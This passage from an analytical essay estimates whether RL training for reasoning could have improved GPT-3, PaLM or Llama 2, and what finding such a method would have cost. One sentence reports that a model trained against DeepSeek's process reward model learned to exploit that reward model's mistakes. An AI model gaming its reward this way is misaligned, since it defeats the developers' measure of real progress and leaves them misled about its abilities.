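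Alibaba reported about 7 trillion tokens of general text for Qwen2-7B and 0.7 trillion tokens of mathematics for the specialised version. Training on both takes about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, only slightly more than GPT-3 took. This is the best evidence that GPT-3's compute was enough for a base model that can learn competition mathematics through RL. It does not show why DeepSeek's first 7B model failed. The mathematical data is a plausible reason, but DeepSeek had also improved its RL methods in the meantime.

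Larger models with similar pretraining compute also got different results. Qwen2.5-32B and R1-Zero's base model had taken almost the same pretraining compute. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B with RL for more than 10,000 steps, about as many as R1-Zero, but the model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero. Differences between the RL runs might explain some of the gap, since DeepSeek gives fewer details for the 32B model.

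### How often a group contains a correct answer

How much signal RL could have drawn from the older models depends on how often a group would have contained a correct response. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, a group of 16 contains a success with probability

**1 − (1 − p)¹⁶**

The table applies this formula to the older models' published scores. The GPT-3 score on GSM8K is for a version OpenAI fine-tuned on written solutions.

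| Model and test | Success rate per attempt | Groups of 16 with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 base, AIME 2024 | 15.6% | 93% |
| Llama 2 70B, MATH | 13.6% | 90% |
| PaLM 540B, MATH | 8.8% | 77% |
| GPT-3, MATH | 5.2% | 57% |
| PaLM 540B and Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | about 57% | nearly 100% |
| GPT-3 after fine-tuning, GSM8K | about 33% | 99.8% |

At V3's success rate of 15.6%, a developer generates about 17 responses for every group of 16 that contains a success. At 1% the number is about 108, and at 0.1% it is about 1,000. A model at 0.1% therefore needs 59 times as much generation as V3 did to get the same amount of usable signal. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both solve well under 1% of AIME problems before RL, so most of the compute spent on AIME would produce no usable signal, and both models had to learn from easier problems.

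The percentages for the older models are upper limits, because the formula treats every problem in a test as equally hard. A model that solves 8.8% of MATH actually solves some problems often and most almost never. In the extreme case, it would always solve the same 8.8%, so every group of attempts at a problem would be all correct or all wrong, and the model would learn nothing from RL. The formula's error can be large. In Havrilla and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 13B solved 3% of GSM8K problems in one attempt. By the formula, it should have solved 95% of them at least once in 96 attempts, but it solved 27%.

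A developer can avoid this by choosing problems that the model sometimes solves. Zeng and colleagues tested the effect of problem difficulty with three training sets of about 8,000 problems each. The easy set combined GSM8K with the lowest level of MATH, the medium set contained MATH levels 1 to 4, and the hard set contained levels 3 to 5. Mistral-7B, the model from 2023, did worse the harder its training problems were. On the hard set it received so few rewards that its responses grew longer without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed.

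The formula predicts this pattern. Zeng and colleagues sampled 8 responses per problem. At Mistral-7B's initial accuracy of 21.2% on GSM8K, up to 85% of these groups of 8 would contain a correct response. At its initial 4.2% on MATH-500, at most 29% would, and the share must be lower still on the hardest levels. Qwen2.5-7B showed the opposite pattern, improving most on the hard set, and its responses became shorter on the easy set.

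The way a developer checks answers can also penalise correct ones. When Zeng and colleagues penalised responses that did not put the final answer in a required format, Llama-3.1-8B failed to improve and eventually collapsed. It had been getting some answers right but formatting them wrongly, so the penalty discouraged correct reasoning. GPT-3 would probably have had the same trouble, because it usually needed worked examples in its prompt to follow a format.

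GPT-3, PaLM and Llama 2 would thus have had a usable training signal on grade-school problems and the easier MATH problems. In 2020, the lack of problem sets was a separate constraint, because MATH and GSM8K were not released until 2021.

### Whether RL can go beyond the base model

Even with a usable signal, the base model may have limited how far RL could improve these models. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RL, varying the number of attempts allowed at each problem. The RL-trained models did better with a single attempt, but their advantage shrank as the number of attempts rose towards 128 and beyond. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, and that the base model limits what the trained model can solve.

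Zeng and colleagues' results with Mistral-Small-24B contradict this, since the gains from RL persisted at 128 attempts. If RL had only made existing solutions more frequent, the base model should have caught up. The trained model also solved more problems in one attempt than the base model did in eight.

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tried to explain the disagreement by studying models whose entire training they controlled. They generated arithmetic word problems from diagrams of the required steps, so they knew exactly how hard each problem was and could check the reasoning as well as the answer. They pretrained models of 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, then trained them with GRPO on problems of various lengths.

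On problems of 2 to 10 operations, RL made the models more accurate on a single attempt but did not increase the share of problems they could solve in 128 attempts. On longer problems, it raised that share by up to 42%, but only if the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally. The gain disappeared when the training problems were too easy or far too hard. By this account, Yue and colleagues found little new ability because they tested mathematics and code that pretraining had already covered well.

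A second experiment tested whether RL could transfer the skill to problems set in an unfamiliar context, such as a school instead of a zoo. It could not when such problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. When they made up 1%, RL could transfer the skill even to problems that needed 20 operations, although the pretraining examples in that context had needed only two.

Zhang and colleagues also split a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and RL. On the hardest problems, combining the two beat RL alone by 10.8%. Mid-training with a little RL worked best on problems just beyond the pretraining range, while the hardest problems needed more RL.

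Pretraining one of these models takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly 1/50,000 of GPT-3's compute. Very little compute can therefore produce a base model that RL improves, if the data covers the right skills. But these models only had to learn arithmetic stories written from templates, so the 1% threshold may not apply to a general language model. For scale, 1% of GPT-3's training data would have been 3 billion tokens.

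Even if RL only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, as Yue and colleagues argue, it could have improved the older models a great deal. Minerva 62B solved 27.6% of MATH problems in one attempt and, excluding lucky answers, an estimated 68% or more within 256 attempts. At best, RL of this kind could have more than doubled the single-attempt score.

### Why Qwen responds better than Llama

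Several groups have tried to find out what a base model needs by training Qwen and Llama models in the same way. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used TinyZero's code to train Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown for 250 steps of PPO, with four responses per puzzle. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%.

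The researchers used GPT-4o mini to look for four behaviours in the responses: checking a result, giving up a failing approach (backtracking), setting an intermediate goal, and working backwards from the target. Before any RL, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. The researchers then changed the data Llama was trained on before RL and repeated the RL.

| Extra training before RL | Llama's result after RL |
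|---|---|
| None | about 30% |
| Countdown solutions that show the behaviours | as good as Qwen or better |
| Solutions that show the behaviours but reach wrong answers | as good as with correct answers |
| Empty reasoning, or filler text of the same length | about 30–35% |
| 8.3 million tokens of mathematics rich in the behaviours | about as good as Qwen |
| 8.3 million tokens of mathematics with few of them | little improvement |

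Llama needed examples of checking and backtracking, and RL then made these behaviors more frequent because they led to rewards. The result with wrong answers shows that Llama did not simply copy better solutions, and the result with filler text shows that longer responses alone were not enough.

Training a 3.2-billion-parameter model on 8.3 million tokens takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, around a millionth of the compute Meta used to pretrain it. More pretraining compute did not reliably produce the same behaviours. Gandhi and colleagues also examined Llama-3.1-70B, which took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain on about 15 trillion tokens, two and a half times PaLM's compute. The 70B model used these behaviours more than the 3B model did, but still rarely backtracked.

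Countdown rewards trial and error more than most mathematics does. *OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the same two base models on competition problems from MATH, using GRPO with 16 responses per problem. Qwen improved steadily, but Llama gained little and its score on GSM8K fell. Llama tended to answer at once and then repeat itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit, much like the small models in DeepSeek's early attempts.

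Wang and colleagues then tried different kinds of mid-training on Llama, with 20 billion tokens each:

- Mathematical web pages from a collection called MegaMath-Web-Pro led to large gains in the RL stage that followed. Those from another collection, FineMath-4plus, barely helped.
- Adding long worked solutions with self-correction helped further, but made RL unstable, with sudden drops in accuracy.
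- Adding a small share of ordinary instructions and replies made better use of short worked solutions and kept response lengths steadier.

In the full version, they trained Llama on 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text and then on 20 billion tokens with more worked solutions. After RL, the models matched Qwen2.5 models of the same size. For the 3B model, this mid-training takes about 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 9,400 A100-hours at 40% utilisation, which costs $9,400 to $19,000 at $1 to $2 an hour. Training GPT-3 on the same 220 billion tokens would have taken 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP because it has so many more parameters. That is nearly three-quarters of the compute used for its original pretraining, so OpenAI would have done better to start again with a smaller model.

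Standard practice in 2021 might also have limited the gains from RL. A laboratory would normally have fine-tuned its model on human solutions first. Zeng and colleagues tried this with Mistral-Small-24B and about 15,000 short solutions. The fine-tuned models scored higher than the model without fine-tuning at the start of RL but lower at the end, and they checked their work less often. More fine-tuning made the effect worse. Without any fine-tuning, the share of responses with checking or backtracking rose from almost zero to about half during RL.

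### Compute inherited from larger models

The comparison of Qwen2.5-3B with GPT-3 counts only the compute used to train each model. Newer models may also benefit from compute that someone else used earlier to train a larger model, because a developer can have the larger model write or rewrite training text for a smaller one. OpenAI had no stronger model to use this way for GPT-3 in 2020.

This objection is serious because much of the evidence above involves inherited compute. Zeng and colleagues attribute some of Qwen2.5's initial abilities to synthetic data (text generated by other models). DeepSeek says it did not intentionally add synthetic data to V3's pretraining data, but *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some of the web pages in it contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. Gandhi and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write their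 Countdown examples and Qwen2.5-32B to select and rewrite their mathematical text.

For *OctoThinker*, Wang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B to clean up and rewrite a corpus of 73.8 billion tokens. This took roughly 2 × 10²² FLOP, about five times as much as mid-training the 3B model, not counting the 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to pretrain the 70B model. FineMath-4plus, the collection that barely helped, consists of selected web pages that no model had rewritten, which suggests that the rewriting matters.

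Inherited compute explains other results less well. When Mistral released Mistral-Small-24B, it said it had used no synthetic data. Zeng and colleagues still raised the model's score from 43.6% to 70.6% on MATH-500 and from 0.5% to 13.1% on AIME. Mistral has not disclosed the number of training tokens, but unless it used more than 17 trillion, the model took less compute to train than PaLM. Like V3's, its training data may have included chatbot answers from the web.

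DeepSeekMath's 7B base model, from early 2024, learned much of its mathematics from web pages that DeepSeek selected with a simple classifier. Its pretraining took at most about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, less than GPT-3's. RL raised its score on MATH-500 from 19.4% to 39.6%, and Zeng and colleagues found that it checked its answers three to four times as often afterwards. However, its score on AIME only rose from zero to 0.6%.

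People could also have written some of the material that large models now supply, if someone had known it was worth paying for. The examples that helped Llama with Countdown did not even need correct answers. The 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text correspond to about 6 million words. If writers produced 500 words an hour and were paid $30 an hour, writing that text from scratch would have taken about 12,000 hours and cost about $370,000, less than a tenth of the lowest estimate of GPT-3's rental cost.

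The case is less clear for competition mathematics. Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3% on AIME with roughly GPT-3's compute, but Alibaba had used Qwen2-72B to generate part of its mathematical data. Pretraining the larger model on 7 trillion tokens took about 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Including all of that compute brings the total to 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third more than PaLM used. Google could have supplied that much in 2022, but OpenAI would have needed eleven times GPT-3's compute in 2020. This total is still incomplete, because Qwen2-72B was itself trained on text from a web that by then contained a good deal of chatbot output.

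## What it costs to find the method, as against running it once

The calculations for GPT-3, PaLM and Llama 2 assume that the laboratory already knew what to run. DeepSeek's 147,000 GPU-hours covered one use of a method that worked. A laboratory in 2021 would have had to find that method, paying for runs that collapsed and base models that never improved. On this objection, comparing R1's $294,000 with the budgets of 2020 to 2023 relies on hindsight, and the comparison should use the cost of the whole research programme.

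### What the $294,000 leaves out

*DeepSeek-R1* mentions much work that its cost table omits. DeepSeek first tested its approach on A100s with a model of about 30 billion parameters, and says the promising results gave it the confidence to move up to V3. The table also omits RL on the four base models that DeepSeek tried besides V3. One of these, Qwen2.5-32B, may be the model in the A100 test. DeepSeek gives no GPU-hours for any of this work.

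The model sizes allow a rough estimate. Those four models have about 63 billion active parameters between them, and V3 has 37 billion. If DeepSeek had put each of the four through a full R1-Zero-sized stage, together they would have taken 1.7 times R1-Zero's compute, or about 172,000 H800-hours at the same efficiency. That would raise the bill from $294,000 to about $640,000. The true figure could be higher, because DeepSeek says the small models failed "consistently", which suggests repeated attempts, or lower, because few teams let a failing run continue for 10,000 steps.

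DeepSeek also spent time on approaches it abandoned, including a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step and to judge whether a step was correct. The model being trained also learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and retraining the reward model would have taken more compute.

Staff probably cost more than the chips. The paper lists 18 core contributors. At an assumed $100,000 a year each, six months of their time would cost $900,000, three times the disclosed chip cost. That excludes the annotators who rewrote and checked reasoning examples.

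The best-known criticism of DeepSeek's cost figures is SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), which compared the roughly $6 million quoted for V3 to quoting one line of a bill of materials as the price of the product. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. It put DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million to operate them. These are estimates, not disclosed figures.

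The criticism is right about what a final-run cost omits, but the $1.6 billion isn't the cost of the R1 programme, because the two companies also used the chips for trading, serving customers and other research. R1's 147,000 GPU-hours would have occupied a fleet of 50,000 chips for about three hours.

Patel and colleagues also suspected that DeepSeek had left R1's compute out of its first paper to avoid revealing that it had more chips than it admitted. They expected generating the fine-tuning data to take an especially large amount of compute. DeepSeek's own later figures don't support the suspicion, since R1 needed only 512 chips and creating that data took about 3% of the GPU-hours.

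### The share of research compute that goes to final runs

A more systematic way to estimate programme cost is to compare a company's whole research budget with the cost of the models it released. Denain and Wu did this for three companies.

| Company | Spending period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
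| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |

The last column is 1 divided by the share. For the two Chinese companies, the spending comes from the documents they published before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched this spending to models released about a quarter later, since companies pay for research before a release. They also simulated the uncertainty in utilisation and prices.

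The shares are rough estimates. About 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which might have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the research budget still includes the work on video.

The OpenAI figure has a weaker basis. Epoch AI took it from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over, and warns that they are not completely reliable. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute spread over "multiple years", which Epoch AI assumed meant two years and therefore $2 billion spent in 2024. Epoch AI could only assume that the RL behind the o-series took between 1% and 30% as much compute as the base model.

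Applying these multipliers to R1 gives a programme cost of $1.3 million to $3.1 million. The next table applies them to the shorter RL stages that would have fitted the older models' context windows, using the costs calculated in earlier sections.

| RL stage | Final run | Programme, at 4.4 to 10.4 times | Base model's pretraining, final run only |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 on DeepSeek-V3 | $0.29 million | $1.3–3.1 million | $5.3 million |
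| GPT-3, 1,750-token responses | $0.4–1.2 million | $1.9–13 million | $5.3 million |
| PaLM 540B, 1,750-token responses | $0.4–2.3 million | $1.8–24 million | $9–17 million |
| Llama 2 70B, 3,500-token responses | $0.09–0.53 million | $0.4–5.5 million | $1.7–3.4 million |

At the top of these ranges, the search would have cost more than pretraining the model it was meant to improve. That would have been a serious commitment for OpenAI in 2020, but by the end of 2022 it would have been about a third of the estimated cost of GPT-4's final training run.

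The last column overstates RL's relative cost, because pretraining needed experiments too. Including development compute, using Cottier and colleagues' range, would bring the cost of GPT-3 to between $6 million and $21 million.

A company-wide multiplier is a doubtful measure of the search for a single method. It may be too high, because a research budget also pays for other products and for next year's models. It could also be too low, because these companies were mostly improving methods they already knew worked, while a laboratory in 2021 would have had more possibilities to rule out. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can skip experiments that others have done. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

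### ScaleRL: a search with its hours recorded

One group has published the compute used in a search for a better RL recipe. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, mostly training a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics. They wanted to predict from a short run how well a method would do in a long one. To do so, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the model's pass rate, R, on 1,000 problems kept out of training:

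**R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)ᴮ)**

C is the compute used so far and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, M is the compute at which the pass rate has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A change to the recipe can raise the ceiling or let the pass rate approach the same ceiling with less compute.

The first experiments changed one thing at a time, in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 hours, and several changes seemed to raise the ceiling. Computing the model's last layer in 32-bit precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Changing the loss function, the formula that turns rewards into updates, also raised it substantially.

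Khatri and colleagues then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and reversed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. Nearly all the runs had the same ceiling, within the 0.02 margin of error, and differed mainly in speed. They kept all the choices anyway, partly because some prevent instability in other settings. In the combined recipe, the 32-bit layer made little difference to the 8B model but helped a larger one.

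Longer responses, larger batches and a larger model still raised the ceiling.

| ScaleRL run | Ceiling (A) | GPU-hours to half the gain (M) |
|---|---|---|
| 8B model, standard settings | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Larger batch (2,048 instead of 768) | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Responses up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Llama 4 Scout, 17 billion active parameters | 0.710 | 4,242 |

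A team that compared response lengths in a short trial of 2,542 hours would have dropped the longer setting, even though it was better. By then, according to the fitted curves, the standard run has made half of its total gain, while the run with longer responses has made only about 6% of its total gain.

A GB200 has roughly two and a half times the H800's arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, so the whole study used the equivalent of about 1 million H800-hours, which would cost $2 million at $2 an hour. The H800-hour figure is about seven times R1's GPU-hours, within the range that Denain and Wu's shares imply. The longest run took 100,000 GB200-hours, a quarter of the study's total.

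Converted to older chips by peak speed, the same study's compute equals 8 million V100-hours, more than twice what GPT-3's pretraining took. On Google's TPU v4, it equals 3.6 million chip-hours, 43% of what PaLM's pretraining took.

But this compute went into refining a method, not discovering it. Khatri and colleagues started from published recipes and a model already fine-tuned on 32 billion tokens, including reasoning examples. DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero months before anyone published such a study, using settings that Khatri and colleagues found unstable in long runs on their own model.

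### How small a promising run could have been

A laboratory deciding whether to continue only needs to see that the pass rate is rising. In most of Khatri and colleagues' runs, it rose quickly and almost linearly during roughly the first 1,000 steps, which took about 1,500 GB200-hours. At 768 responses per step, 1,000 steps produce 768,000 responses, about as many as OpenAI sampled for its verifier in 2021.

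Based on the earlier figures, such a pilot on GPT-3 with 400-token responses would have cost about $14,000 at 10% utilisation and $41,000 at 3.5%. On the 6-billion-parameter version, it would have cost $500 to $1,400. A hundred failed pilots on the smaller model would have cost at most $140,000, less than 3% of the $5.3 million for GPT-3's pretraining.

The result would also have been easy to detect. A rise in a model's score from 5% to 10% on 1,000 test problems is more than four times its standard error. Havrilla and colleagues saw a far larger rise with Llama 2 13B, although part of it came from learning the answer format.

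A small run is much less useful for predicting how far the improvement will go. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that the plateau in Khatri and colleagues' curve usually appears far beyond the compute that most teams can afford. It also examines a simpler rule, in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score. Both fit the data well, but their forecasts were highly reliable only for average scores in mathematics, and only up to about twice the compute already used. Khatri and colleagues' forecast for their longest run also covered one doubling, from 50,000 hours to 100,000. A $41,000 pilot would therefore have supported a forecast for an $82,000 run, but not for a $1 million run.

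A failed pilot would have been even harder to interpret. Without R1 as evidence that the method can work, a laboratory that got results like those of DeepSeek's small models could reasonably have concluded that the method does not work. To test whether the base model was the problem, the laboratory would have needed a better one. Pretraining another GPT-3 would have cost about $5 million, but training an existing small model further on mathematics was much cheaper. The 21,500 chip-hours Google used to do this for Minerva 8B would have cost $23,000 to $43,000 at the cloud prices used earlier.

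### Costly experiments, missing confidence or a better use for the chips

Khatri and colleagues write that dependence on large-scale experiments "sidelines most of the academic community", and a comparison with university computing resources makes this convincing. One of their 16,000-GPU-hour runs equals about 128,000 A100-hours, 24 times what even a well-equipped group in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey could have used in four weeks.

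The cost of experiments explains the delay less well for OpenAI and Google. OpenAI had already paid for RL on this scale with Dota 2. If cost had been the obstacle, pilots costing a few thousand dollars should have appeared soon after the MATH and GSM8K problem sets were released in 2021. But OpenAI reportedly began work on reasoning models only in 2023.

A stronger version of the argument is that some algorithmic advances depend on compute because they help only at a large scale, so a small experiment would miss them. Khatri and colleagues found that methods that look better in short runs can end up worse in long ones, which supports this. DeepSeek drew a similar lesson from its small models and recommends testing RL on large, capable ones. But Zeng and colleagues' success with Qwen2.5-0.5B shows that RL can have a visible effect at a very small scale if the base model is suitable.

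R1 followed o1 by only four months, which suggests that developers had lacked confidence that the method would work. Denain and Wu list learning "that something is possible" among the ways that followers save on research. Patel and colleagues argue instead that DeepSeek was fast because reasoning RL was a new field with easy gains, where a company could improve a model quickly with less compute than pretraining required.

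DeepSeek, however, had already applied GRPO to mathematics when o1 appeared, and Cobbe and colleagues had come close to the basic idea in 2021. But they and others lacked evidence that rewarding correct solutions would keep improving a model for thousands of steps. The results published before o1 gave little reason to expect this, and the plateau that Havrilla and colleagues reported in early 2024 cast doubt on it.

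Looking for an RL method also had an opportunity cost, because the same chips could have been used for pretraining, which offered a fairly predictable return. From 2020 to 2022, a laboratory could expect a larger model trained on more text to be better at almost everything, while RL on mathematics might have produced nothing. Patel and colleagues say that robust gains from pretraining had become more expensive and harder to achieve by the time reasoning models appeared, which would explain why companies then turned to RL.

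Opportunity cost is a good explanation for why nobody ran a $10 million search in 2021, but not for why nobody ran pilots, since even the $41,000 version would have displaced less than 1% of GPT-3's pretraining. By early 2022, OpenAI also had evidence from InstructGPT that RL could be a better investment than a larger model. But that result concerned human preferences, and it may have drawn OpenAI's RL researchers towards chatbots instead of mathematics.

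Even after o1, higher research spending did not remove the uncertainty about method. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. When writing about GPT-5, Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs only once the company had worked out how to scale post-training productively.
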